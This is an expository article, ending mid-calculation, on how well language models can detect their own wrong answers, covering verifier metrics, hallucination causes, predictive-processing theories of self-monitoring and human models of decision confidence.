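# Whether a language model can detect its own errors, by self-monitoring or with a separate verifier

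## What error detection means and how it is measured

Error detection is the task of deciding whether a language model's answer is right without access to the correct answer. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right, so readers often cannot recognize a wrong answer by its style. Researchers have tried two broad approaches. In the first, a process inside the model predicts whether its answer is right, an idea that draws on research into how brains monitor their own decisions. In the second, another model checks the answer.

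In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered that it was "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and that he completed it at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. The university is right, but the actual title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", and the year was 2001.

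Four kinds of check might have caught this error. The model itself may have contained a signal, such as a low probability on the words of the title. Someone could also have asked the same model again. When Kalai and colleagues asked another model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday three times, they got three different dates, all wrong, and the disagreement would have been a warning. A different model could have examined the answer or given its own. Chatbots from DeepSeek and Meta gave two other titles, at Harvard and MIT, so a comparison would have shown that at least two of the three were wrong, though not that all three were. Finally, a library catalogue would have shown that the title was wrong.

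The generator is the model that produces the answer. A monitor is any process, inside or outside the generator, that judges whether the answer is right. A verifier is a model that receives a question and a proposed answer, and accepts, rejects or scores the answer. In self-verification, the same model is both generator and verifier.

### Why a fluent answer can be wrong

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one: the name DEEPSEEK may reach the model as D/EEP/SEE/K. At each step the network computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

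p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. T is the temperature, which the user or developer sets. A higher temperature shifts probability from the highest-scoring tokens to the others, so repeated runs differ more.

Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give an answer a probability of 0.36. Long answers nearly always score low on this measure, so researchers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead, as Cacioli does in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026).

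This number describes how likely the text is, which is related to its truth but not the same. For any one person there are 364 wrong birthdays that fit the sentence as well as the right one. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained on entirely error-free text should still make such errors. They use the model as a classifier that counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and consider how often this classifier is wrong on an even mix of true statements and random false ones. The share of errors in what the model writes is at least about twice that misclassification rate. (The bound subtracts two terms, which are small if false alternatives far outnumber true ones and if the model's probabilities match actual frequencies.) For facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, the bound depends on how many appear only once in the training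 text. If 20% of the birthdays there do, a model fresh from that training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Further training could teach the model to reply "I don't know". But most of the standard tests developers compete on give no credit for that reply, so a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains.

### Slips, gaps and learned falsehoods

A chance slip is a wrong answer to a question that the same model answers correctly on another attempt. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) gives an example in which a model is asked for the target of the drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Small changes in wording can also make a model answer wrongly. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues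 (2024) took questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts and then altered the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B, which had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, switched to the Arctic fox under a prompt that asked for entirely factual and precise answers. Across three models, two question sets and four styles of prompt, between 4% and 24% of the answers to such well-known questions were wrong. The rate was highest when the prompt already contained wrong answers to other questions.

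When a model lacks a fact, it produces something of the right form instead, as with Kalai's birthday. Such gaps in knowledge may be rarer than they look, at least in the largest models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encode 95–98% of the facts in its test, yet fail to recall 26–34% of them when answering directly, and 11–12% even when they reason first. Whether the model holds the fact also affects how easily an error can be corrected once it is caught. Simhi and colleagues found that adding an instruction to be accurate corrected 9–51% of errors when the model held the fact, and at most 3.2% when it did not.

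A learned falsehood is a wrong answer that the training text itself made likely, such as a popular misconception. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of questions that invite such answers, calls them "imitative falsehoods". They are hard for a monitor to detect because they lack the usual warning signs of low probability and variation between attempts. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) resampled each wrong answer 15 times and labelled it a self-consistent error if every sample meant the same as the original. All four types of monitor they tested did worse on these errors than on errors that varied. They did not determine how many self-consistent errors come from misconceptions in the training data, so repetition is only a rough sign of a learned falsehood.

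Some failures don't fit neatly into any of these descriptions. For example, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in DEEPSEEK in ten trials, probably because it processes tokens rather than individual letters.

### Detecting, locating and correcting

Detecting a wrong answer, finding the step where the reasoning went wrong, and correcting the answer are separate abilities. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 pieces of step-by-step reasoning and marked the first logical mistake in each. In one, a model sorts four words alphabetically. Its fourth step drops "hypochlorite" from the list, but the fifth step restores it, and the final answer is right. A monitor that checks the reasoning should flag step four, even though one that checks only the answer should accept it.

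Human annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where such mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of the five models in the study, found the exact location (or correctly reported that there was no mistake) in 52.9% of cases. Finding a mistake was harder for the models than correcting it, and their performance improved on all five tasks when Tyen and colleagues gave them the true location.

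Models have improved a good deal since 2023, but they are still worse at locating errors than at detecting them. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers models that use tools over many steps, the strongest model labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first error in only 65.8% of cases, probably because an early mistake causes later ones that are easier to see. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggle to locate the faulty step in a mathematical solution even when given the reference solution.

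Scores for the two abilities are therefore not interchangeable. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026), for example, scores methods by the harmonic mean of two rates: the share of sound reasoning that a method accepts, and the share of faulty reasoning in which it identifies the first wrong step. A method that flags all faulty reasoning but always identifies the wrong step scores zero.

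### Measuring a monitor that accepts or rejects

For detection alone, the set-up is simple. The monitor receives a question and an answer and returns a verdict, and researchers compare the verdict with a label derived from a reference answer that the monitor never receives. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the monitor accepts (many papers call it the false positive rate). The false rejection rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. Accepted-answer accuracy is the share of accepted answers that are right. Subtracting the generator's own accuracy from it gives the verifier gain, a measure that Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*

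An invented example shows why several of these measures are necessary. Suppose a generator answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. Verifier A accepts 95% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Verifier B accepts 70% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones.

| Per 1,000 answers | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 665 | 490 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 180 | 30 |
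| Right answers rejected | 35 | 210 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 120 | 270 |
| Answers judged correctly | 785 (78.5%) | 760 (76%) |
| Accepted-answer accuracy | 665/845 = 78.7% | 490/520 = 94.2% |
| Verifier gain | 8.7 points | 24.2 points |

A judges more answers correctly, but a user who sees only accepted answers is much better off with B. B also rejects 210 correct answers, compared with 35 for A. These rejections only add computing if the generator simply tries again, but 210 may be too many if each one leaves the user with no answer or sends the question to a human expert.

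Accepted-answer accuracy also depends on the generator. Writing a for the generator's accuracy, it equals

a(1 − false rejection rate) / [a(1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − a)(false acceptance rate)].

If B checks answers to harder questions, which the generator gets right only 30% of the time, and its two error rates stay the same, then 75% of the answers it accepts are right, down from 94%. When the generator is right 95% of the time, a verifier that accepts everything classifies 95% of answers correctly but catches no errors.

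### Measuring a monitor that gives a score

Many monitors return a score, and someone has to choose the minimum score for accepting an answer. Each threshold produces its own pair of error rates. Plotting the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted, for every threshold, gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

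Tan and colleagues, for example, tested error detection on science questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B. A monitor that measures disagreement among repeated answers scored 0.88 when the errors varied, but 0.46, slightly worse than chance, when they were self-consistent. A probe, which is a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations, scored 0.92 and 0.79 on the same two kinds of error.

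The sensitivity index d' comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception. It assumes that right and wrong answers each produce a bell-shaped spread of evidence, both of the same width, and it measures the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. In the form given by Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, and applied here to a verifier,

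d' = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted),

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Verifier A scores 1.645 − 0.253 = 1.39, and verifier B scores 0.524 + 1.282 = 1.81. B is therefore better at telling right from wrong, in addition to being stricter. If A became strict enough to accept only 10% of wrong answers, it would accept about 54% of right ones, on the same assumptions. Its accepted answers would then be right about 93% of the time, close to B's figure, though there would be only about 411 of them against B's 520. Most of A's weak showing in the table comes from a lenient threshold, which a user with access to its scores could change.

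AUROC says nothing about where the threshold lies, and it can rise for reasons that have little to do with better answers. Cacioli raised the temperature of three small models from 0.1 to 2.0 and found that the AUROC of their answer probabilities went up by 0.07 to 0.15, while accuracy fell, in one case from 59.2% to 33.6%. (The marking was automatic, and a human spot check showed that it scored many right answers as wrong. All of these measures are only as good as the labels behind them.)

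Separating right from wrong answers is also distinct from calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Servajean and Servajean give the example of someone who reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. These ratings separate the answers perfectly but are terribly calibrated. AUROC also tends to rise with the model's performance on the underlying task, with a rank correlation of 0.9 in their data. Their preferred measure corrects for this by estimating how much of the information available for the answer also went into the confidence rating, where 1 means all of it. GPT-5 and two other models scored between about 0.65 and 0.90 on simple two-choice tasks.

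### What "reliably" could mean

In the weakest sense, a monitor is reliable if it does better than chance, with an AUROC above 0.5 or a d' above zero. Verifiers A and B both meet this standard, as do the three models that Servajean and Servajean tested. Better-than-chance performance is worth establishing, but it is little help in deciding whether to use the monitor.

A more practical standard is whether the monitor is useful for filtering, which depends on how serious an error is. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule for tests that sets an explicit penalty for errors. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds t. With t at 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and over the 1,000 questions above A's filter scores 665 − 180 = 485 points, against 460 for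 B and 400 with no filter. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and the scores are 220 for B, −955 for A and −2,000 with no filter. The benefit of filtering is also limited. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) compared models that withheld the half of their answers in which they had least confidence. Those whose confidence was more informative gained more accuracy, but final accuracy depended mainly on initial accuracy.

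The strictest standard is that people can act on accepted answers without checking them further. Verifier B would fail this standard for most medical or legal purposes, because about one in 17 of the answers it accepts is wrong. Its false acceptance rate of 10% is also an average, which could combine a rate near zero for chance slips with a much higher one for learned falsehoods. A monitor used without supervision needs a low false acceptance rate for each kind of error that will occur, on questions as difficult as the ones people will ask.

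## How predictive-processing accounts explain self-monitoring

Predictive processing, or predictive coding, is the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own input and uses the difference between prediction and input to correct itself. In this theory, error signals are part of the brain's ordinary operation, so it is a natural source of ideas about how a system could notice its own mistakes.

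In *Predictive Coding*, Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) trace the idea to Hermann von Helmholtz, a 19th-century physicist and physiologist who described perception as unconscious inference. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard turned it into an influential network model of the visual cortex in 1999, and the neuroscientist Karl Friston later gave it a general statistical form.

### Predictions down, errors up

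The theory arranges brain areas in levels. Levels near the senses represent fine detail, such as patches of light and dark, while higher ones represent things such as faces. Each level predicts the activity of the level below and sends that prediction down. The lower level compares the prediction with its actual activity and sends the difference, called the prediction error, back up. The higher level then adjusts its estimate to reduce the error. These adjustments are quick changes in how neurons fire. Over a longer period, the connections between neurons also change, which improves later predictions.

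Rao and Ballard's network showed how predictive coding could explain why some neurons in the visual cortex fire when a bar ends just outside the area they respond to, but not when it extends well beyond that area. A simple detector that received information only from its own area couldn't distinguish the two cases. In the network, a higher level predicts that the bar will continue, and the neuron fires when that prediction fails. *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* (2021) notes that many aspects of the theory as a whole still need experimental corroboration.

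### A worked example

Bogacz (2017), in *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning*, explains the arithmetic with an animal that judges the size of a piece of food from the light it reflects. The light depends on the food's area, so food of size x should give a reading of x². The version here adds a second level to his example. Level 1 estimates the size of this piece of food, x₁, and level 2 estimates the typical size of food in this place, x₂. From long experience the animal expects x₂ to be 3. If the light reading is u, there are three prediction errors:

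ε₀ = (u − x₁²) / Σ₀

ε₁ = (x₁ − x₂) / Σ₁

ε₂ = (x₂ − 3) / Σ₂

Each Σ is a variance, which describes how large that kind of mismatch usually is. Its inverse, 1/Σ, is the precision, the estimated reliability of the error. Dividing by a large variance gives an unreliable error little weight. The two estimates then change at these rates:

rate of change of x₁ = 2x₁ε₀ − ε₁

rate of change of x₂ = ε₁ − ε₂

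The factor 2x₁ is the slope of x₁², which is how fast the predicted light changes with the estimated size. Each estimate changes in response to the error from the level below and to its own difference from the prediction made by the level above. *Relaxing the Constraints on Predictive Coding Models* (2020) points out that errors therefore have to travel upwards.

Suppose the light reading is 2, all three variances are 1, and both estimates start at 3. Level 1 predicts a reading of 9, so the first error is −7 and x₁ falls sharply. Once x₁ is below x₂, the error between them pulls x₂ down too. The system settles at x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 2.25. Based on the light alone, the size estimate would be about 1.41, so the animal's expectations raise it slightly.

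If the animal's eye is much less reliable, with Σ₀ = 100, the same reading leaves the estimates at about 2.54 and 2.77. Food of that size should give a reading of about 6.5, but the actual reading is still 2. The mismatch of 4.5 remains, but it has almost no effect because it is divided by 100.

### Predicting one's own errors

A system of this kind makes predictions about its own predictions in two ways. First, it can learn the variances. In Bogacz's update rules, each variance stops changing on average when it equals the mean squared mismatch, so the system in effect keeps a record of how wrong each kind of prediction usually is. Second, Friston later proposed that higher levels predict precision and that this is how attention works, according to *Semantic and episodic memories in a predictive coding model of the neocortex* (2025). The animal could then discount what it sees at dusk before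 any particular error occurs. But a variance only describes the usual size of an error, not whether the current estimate is wrong.

The other way is to predict the errors themselves. Alexander and Brown (2018) propose in *Frontal cortex function as derived from hierarchical predictive coding* that a major function of the prefrontal cortex is to predict likely prediction errors. In their hierarchical error representation model, the medial (inner) part of the prefrontal cortex compares the outcome of a response with the expected outcome. The lateral (outer) part learns which cues come before an error. When such a cue appears again, the lateral part keeps the expected error in working memory and uses it to adjust the prediction at the level below. Any error that remains becomes the outcome that the next level up predicts.

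Alexander and Womelsdorf (2021), in *Interactions of Medial and Lateral Prefrontal Cortex in Hierarchical Predictive Coding*, apply the model to a task for monkeys. A monkey sees a red and a green pattern, one moving up and the other down, and has to report the direction of whichever colour currently earns a reward. After training, the model stores the direction at its lower level and the colour at its higher level. In simplified numbers, a right response counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The direction alone gives a prediction of 0.5 for the response "up", because "up" is right half the time. The higher level learns that the error in this prediction is +0.5 when the upward pattern has the rewarded colour and −0.5 when it doesn't. Adding this expected error to 0.5 gives the correct prediction of 1 or 0.

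The model also reproduces an effect of damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex. In people with this damage, a brain response that normally follows errors also appears after correct responses. When Alexander and Brown removed the corresponding context information from their model, it produced error signals after both correct and incorrect responses, because every outcome was unexpected. They used the same parameters in all their simulations. The model's activity correlated with human brain activity at 0.70 and 0.75 in two conditions of one earlier experiment. They call the work a proof of principle and do not claim to have excluded other models.

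The main limitation for error detection is how the model learns. At the lowest level, it calculates errors from outside feedback on whether the response was right. It can later anticipate errors in familiar situations, but only because something outside it once identified similar ones. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be training on answers that someone had already marked, as with networks that learn to predict their own loss.

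### Comparing an action with its intended result

Some errors are detectable without outside feedback. When people move their eyes, the image on the retina shifts but the world seems to stay still, whereas it seems to move when they press gently on an eyeball. Helmholtz concluded that the brain records its own movement commands and uses them to cancel the visual changes it expects.

Comparator accounts of action build on this idea. The brain keeps a copy of each motor command (an efference copy), and a forward model predicts the command's result. If the predicted result differs from the intended one, the brain can register a slip before any consequences appear, and it can compare again when sensory feedback arrives. In speech, the same mechanism would register a mismatch when someone means to say "left" but says "right". *A perspective on neural and cognitive mechanisms of error commission*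 contrasts this mismatch hypothesis with conflict monitoring, in which the warning comes from two competing responses being active at nearly the same time, without any comparison between the action and a plan.

Frömer, Nassar and colleagues (2021), in *Response-based outcome predictions and confidence regulate feedback processing and learning*, tested how well people can predict their own errors. Forty participants had to learn by trial and error how long to wait after a tone before pressing a button. After each press, but before learning the result, they marked on a scale how much too early or too late they thought they had been, and how confident they were in that judgement.

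Over nearly 10,000 trials, participants' predictions followed the direction and size of their actual timing errors, and did so more closely when participants were more confident. Participants whose confidence better matched the accuracy of their predictions improved more during the experiment, although they were not more accurate overall. In recordings of electrical activity in the brain, one response to feedback, which grows when an outcome is worse than expected, depended on how the result compared with the participant's own prediction. The size of the timing error had no reliable effect on this response once the analysis accounted for that comparison.

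Frömer and colleagues explain these results with a model that has a noisy efference copy. It predicts its error as

predicted error = (c − i) × s,

where i is the intended time, c is the efference copy's estimate of the actual time, and s converts the difference to the feedback scale. The actual error depends on r − t, the actual time minus the target. Suppose the target is 60 units, but a participant thinks it is 50, aims for 50 and presses at 45. A perfect efference copy would show that the press was 5 units early, when in fact it was 15 units early. The other 10 come from a mistaken belief about the target, which the efference copy can't reveal. If the participant pressed at exactly 50, the predicted error would be zero and the actual error 10.

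The participants' behaviour fits this. In the early blocks, when they knew little about the target, they tended to place their predictions near the middle of the scale. (The experiment does not establish that their predictions came from an efference copy, since they could also have judged the interval after pressing the button.)

For a language model, the comparable case would be a chance slip, in which the model represents the right answer but writes another. A learned falsehood is different because someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and says "Sydney" has given the answer they intended.

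### Checking two models against each other

In *From internal models toward metacognitive AI*, Kawato and Cortese (2021) propose a monitor that doesn't need the right answer. They pair each forward model with an inverse model. In vision, the inverse model infers an object from an image, and the forward model reconstructs the image from the object. If both are accurate and suited to the situation, they should agree. A large mismatch can mean that the pair is irrelevant to the task (a visual pair in total darkness, for example), that the forward model has not learned enough, or that the inverse model is unsuitable.

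The brain would contain many such pairs, for different senses and levels. A network in the prefrontal cortex, which Kawato and Cortese call the cognitive reality monitoring network, collects their mismatches. For each pair it calculates

e² = (mismatch between the two models)² + w × (reward prediction error)²

where the reward prediction error is the difference between expected and actual reward, and w sets its weight. It then gives each pair a share of responsibility:

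share of pair k = exp(−e_k²/σ²) / Σ_j exp(−e_j²/σ²)

The parameter σ² controls how strongly the network favours pairs with small errors. At higher levels, the network also multiplies the result by a prior estimate of which pairs are suitable. Pairs with larger shares of responsibility have more influence on perception, action and learning. If one pair has most of the responsibility, the person can monitor the process it carries out, but this monitoring does not arise when the shares are nearly equal.

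The formula compares the pairs with one another, so it can miss a failure that affects all of them. With σ² = 1 and squared errors of 1, 2 and 4, the pairs get shares of about 71%, 26% and 4%. Squared errors of 11, 12 and 14 give the same shares, even though every pair fits much worse. A monitor would also need to use the absolute size of the errors to recognize when none of the pairs fits well.

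Agreement within a pair has a similar weakness, because the two models learn from much the same experience and could acquire the same mistake. Kawato and Cortese's account needs no teacher to label which representations are true, so a small mismatch shows only that the two models are consistent. The reward term adds some outside information, but only about errors that affect reward.

Evidence for the proposal is indirect. In an experiment that Kawato and Cortese cite, participants learned to choose between two actions, and the better action depended on patterns in their own brain activity that they were unaware of. Participants whose confidence more closely matched their accuracy in judging moving dots did better at this task. Over several days, signals of high confidence in the prefrontal cortex became more closely associated with small reward prediction errors. These results are compatible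 with a monitoring network, but they don't show that such a network compares forward and inverse models.

### Misfit and falsehood

All of these accounts explain how a brain could detect a mismatch between a prediction and an input, an action and an intention, or two models of the same object. Detecting a false answer is a different task. Suppose someone firmly expects Adam Kalai's dissertation to have the title that ChatGPT invented for it, and then sees the real title in a library catalogue. The catalogue is right, but the large prediction error shows only that the expectation and the input disagree, not which one is wrong. If the person never consults the catalogue, there may be no error signal.

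A strong expectation can also hide an error in the input. Writers often overlook typing errors in their own text, and predictive processing offers a possible reason. The writer knows what the sentence is meant to say, so higher levels strongly predict the correct word, and the mismatch from a missing letter has too little weight to change what the writer perceives. The animal with the unreliable eye makes the same kind of mistake when it estimates a size of 2.54. There may be a simpler explanation for the missed typing errors, such as the writer's eyes skipping the word. But the equations show that a system can calculate a mismatch correctly and still reach an estimate that doesn't account for it.

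Reliable error detection is hard to infer from predictive processing. The system can reduce prediction error by changing its estimate, its connections or its surroundings, and the weight it gives an error, called precision, affects how it responds. Whether the result is closer to the truth depends on the quality of the input and on whether the precisions match the actual reliability of the signals.

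### How a language model compares

Language models also learn by prediction. During initial training, a standard model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability p to the actual next token. Its loss is −log p, which is about 0.7 if p is 0.5 and 4.6 if p is 0.01. The backpropagation algorithm calculates how each weight contributed to the loss, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. This resembles predictive processing, but the two systems use their errors differently.

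| | Predictive hierarchy | Standard language model |
|---|---|---|
| Signals between levels | Predictions go down and errors go up | Activations go up, and from earlier tokens to later ones |
| Source of the training signal | Errors at every level | Loss at the output |
| Errors during use | Errors revise the current estimates | The model makes one pass per token, with no error to correct |
| Reliability | Each error has an estimated precision | The output probabilities express uncertainty about the next token |
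| Next input | New information from the senses | When writing, a token drawn from the model's own probabilities |

The last row matters most for error detection. A person who reaches for a cup soon feels whether the hand has touched it. When a language model writes a wrong date, that date becomes part of its input. A program can calculate how improbable the date was, but that compares the model's output with its own prediction. Outside text or data can provide an independent comparison. A model can also comment on its earlier text, but next-token training doesn't build in a separate process that checks the answer.

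Changing the architecture would not remove this problem. *Faster Predictive Coding Networks via Better Initialization* (2026) describes artificial networks that are structured much like conventional ones but adjust their activity over repeated steps to reduce the errors at every layer. These networks would have more internal error signals than a standard language model, but the signals would still measure how well the layers fit one another and the input.

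Some evidence suggests that brains predict language differently from language models. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2021), in *Long-range and hierarchical language predictions in brains and algorithms*, used brain scans of 304 people who had listened to short stories. They gave the same stories to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and used its activations to predict activity at each point in the brain. They then added GPT-2's representations of a seven-word window from later in the story. Predictions of brain activity improved most, by an average of 23%, when the window ended eight words ahead. Areas at the front of the brain matched more distant words than areas near the temples did, and areas higher in the language hierarchy matched deeper layers of GPT-2.

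The researchers conclude that the brain predicts several words ahead and at several levels of abstraction. Adding random representations gave no improvement, which is evidence against the view that any extra data would have helped. But later words also carry information about the current topic, so some of the gain could come from a fuller description of what the listener already understands. The scanner also took only one image every 1.5 seconds, and the differences between brain areas were small, about one word in the only comparison with a reported figure.

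An opposing view is that next-token prediction alone is enough for a network to develop comparable structure. Representing the plot of a detective story, for example, helps a model predict the next word, even though the training signal concerns only one token. Caucheteux and colleagues acknowledge the main evidence for this view, which is that the activations of language models already correspond to brain activity, and that the correspondence depends largely on how well the models predict words. Millidge and colleagues likewise take the success of large language models as evidence that simple prediction can produce rich, hierarchical representations. They add that conventional image networks, like the brain, develop a progression from simple to abstract features, but that it is unclear whether deep predictive coding networks do.

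The opposing view has gained support since 2021. Caucheteux and colleagues suggested that language models' shorter range of prediction might explain their weaknesses in summarizing and dialogue, but later models improved greatly at both, though their training was still based on next-token prediction. These later models may therefore represent much of what a monitor would need, including signs that an answer is doubtful. A monitor would still have to read those signs without simply repeating the judgement that produced the answer, a requirement explicit in Fleming and Daw's model of human confidence.

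## Second-order confidence and why independence matters

In the 1960s the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt found that people making fast, simple choices could reliably detect and correct their own errors without feedback. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) reviews his experiments and the research that followed. People were worse at catching their errors when the stimulus appeared only very briefly, which suggests that they normally go on processing it after they respond. Rabbitt compared this to a committee vote in which an early count gives the wrong result and later votes reveal the mistake.

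Correcting an error is partly separate from knowing about it. Corrections can come within 10–20 milliseconds of the error, and people sometimes make them even when the experimenter has told them not to. Reporting an error is slower and voluntary, and people can correct an error without becoming aware of it.

### Electrical signs of an error

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Within about 100 milliseconds of an error, EEG recordings show a negative wave over the front and centre of the head, called the error-related negativity. This wave probably comes from the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. A positive wave, the error positivity, peaks 200–400 milliseconds after the error. Many experiments have used a task in which people identify the middle letter of a string such as SHS and ignore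 its neighbours. With modest time pressure, people can get more than 20% of strings whose letters conflict wrong.

The error positivity, a brain wave that follows mistakes, tracks awareness of them more closely than an earlier wave, the error-related negativity. In one experiment that Yeung and Summerfield describe, participants had to look away from a target. They corrected all their wrong eye movements but noticed only half of them. The error-related negativity was equally large whether or not they noticed, whereas the error positivity was clear only when they did. Yeung and Summerfield conclude that the earlier wave reflects rapid correction and the later one explicit detection, though researchers still disagree about the function of both.

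In another experiment, participants compared brightness under time pressure and then judged whether they had been right. Payments encouraged them to report errors either more readily or less readily. Their judgements fitted a continuous scale from "sure correct" to "sure incorrect" with a movable threshold for reporting an error, and the size of the error positivity followed that scale. Human error detection may therefore work more like a monitor that gives a score than one that only accepts or rejects.

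### Three models of confidence

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, compare three models of how a person could judge their own choice. The person sees moving dots and decides whether they are going left or right. The true direction, d, is −1 for left and +1 for right. The stimulus produces a noisy decision signal in the brain, X_act, whose average is d. The person answers "right" if the signal is positive and "left" otherwise. The models differ in the confidence signal, X_conf, which the person uses to judge the answer.

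In the first-order model, the two signals are identical. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and both directions are equally common, then

P(dots are moving right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2X_act)).

A decision signal of 0.3 leads to the answer "right" with 65% confidence. Confidence can never fall below 50%, because any signal that favoured left would have produced the answer "left". With more than two options, confidence can fall below 50%, but a system that always chooses the most probable option, and reads its confidence from the same probabilities, still can't rate another option higher than the one it chose.

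First-order confidence is still useful. In this example the decision signal is on average 1.29 away from zero when the answer is right and 0.53 away when it is wrong, so wrong answers tend to get lower confidence. Fleming and Daw show that all three models can produce this difference, as well as confidence that rises with stimulus strength for right answers and falls for wrong ones. So a monitor can be less confident about wrong answers without having any separate information about them.

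The post-decisional model adds evidence that arrives after the choice:

X_conf = X_act + X_new.

Suppose the decision signal was 0.3 and the new evidence is −1.2. The total is −0.9, and the same formula now gives a 14% chance that the dots are moving right. The person has already answered "right" but can tell that "left" is more likely. If the new evidence is as reliable as the original signal, about 67% of errors end up with confidence below 50%. The model assumes that the person keeps all the original evidence and adds to it.

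In the second-order model, the decision and confidence signals are different but correlated. The system doesn't have direct access to the decision signal, so it uses the confidence signal and its own action to infer how likely the action was to be right. Fleming and Daw point out that judging another person's decision takes the same calculation. The confidence signal could come from a parallel pathway in the brain, from later activity in the same pathway, or from an imperfect reading of the decision signal. The other two models are special cases of this one.

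### Evidence that arrives after the decision

Behavioural evidence suggests that people continue to process evidence after making a choice. Yeung and Summerfield describe an experiment by Resulaj and colleagues in which people moved a handle towards one of two targets to report the direction of moving dots. The dots disappeared as soon as the hand began to move, but some participants changed direction on the way, more often from the wrong target to the right one than the reverse. They must have used information that had reached their eyes but had not yet affected the decision.

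Murphy, Robertson and colleagues (2015), in *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments*, looked for this process in EEG recordings from 28 people. Participants saw colour words, such as "red", for 0.4 seconds each. They had to press a button quickly when the word and the colour of its letters differed, and hold back when they matched or the word repeated the previous one. If they pressed by mistake, they were to press a second button as soon as they noticed. They pressed on about 43% of the trials where they should have held back, and reported an average of 68% of these errors.

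Murphy and colleagues measured a signal over the centre and back of the head that rises as evidence for a decision accumulates. The signal rose before the original press. When participants went on to report an error, it kept rising after the press, and it rose faster when the report came sooner. After undetected errors, it gradually fell. Half of the error reports came more than 560 milliseconds after the word had disappeared, so the later rise could not have come from new visual input.

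The results also suggest that detecting an error involves more than finishing the processing of the image. Slow rhythmic activity over the medial frontal cortex was stronger around errors that participants later detected. Stronger activity predicted faster detection, partly through a faster rise in the evidence signal. Both signals differed between detected and undetected errors from 120 milliseconds before the wrong press, whereas the error-related negativity did not differ between the two kinds of error. Murphy and colleagues could not determine whether the frontal activity represents conflict between two responses or evidence of an error, and their correlations don't establish that it causes detection.

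Detected errors also tended to be fast, with a median response time of 457 milliseconds, compared with 511 for correct presses and 543 for undetected errors. One possible reason is that people who respond too early often get useful evidence afterwards, while those who are wrong after a longer look don't.

In more recent models, evidence still accumulates after a choice. *Flexible Relations Between Confidence and Confidence RTs in Post-Decisional Models of Confidence* describes a model in which accumulation stops at one of two boundaries and the total evidence determines a rating between "certainly wrong" and "certainly correct".

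### The second-order model in numbers

In the full second-order model, both signals have an average of d. Here both also have a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation, ρ, describes how far they share the same noise. The rules are

action a = +1 if X_act > 0, and −1 otherwise

confidence = P(d = a | X_conf, a).

The action is right whenever the decision signal has the same sign as d. This happens with probability Φ(1) = 84.1%, where Φ(y) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below y.

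Suppose the system answers "right" and its confidence signal is x. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the answer is correct:

odds = exp(2x) × Φ[(1 − ρ + ρx) / √(1 − ρ²)] / Φ[(−1 + ρ + ρx) / √(1 − ρ²)].

The term exp(2x) is the evidence from the confidence signal. The rest of the formula is the evidence from the action, which is how much more likely the answer "right" is if the dots are moving right than if they are moving left. Confidence is below one half when the odds are below 1.

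When ρ = 0, the evidence from the action is Φ(1)/Φ(−1) = 0.841/0.159 = 5.30, whatever the value of x. The odds equal 1 when exp(2x) = 1/5.30, which gives x = −0.834. The confidence signal must therefore point fairly strongly left before the system doubts its answer. If the answer "right" is an error, the dots are moving left and the confidence signal averages −1. The probability that it falls below −0.834 is Φ(−0.834 + 1) = Φ(0.166), or 56.6%.

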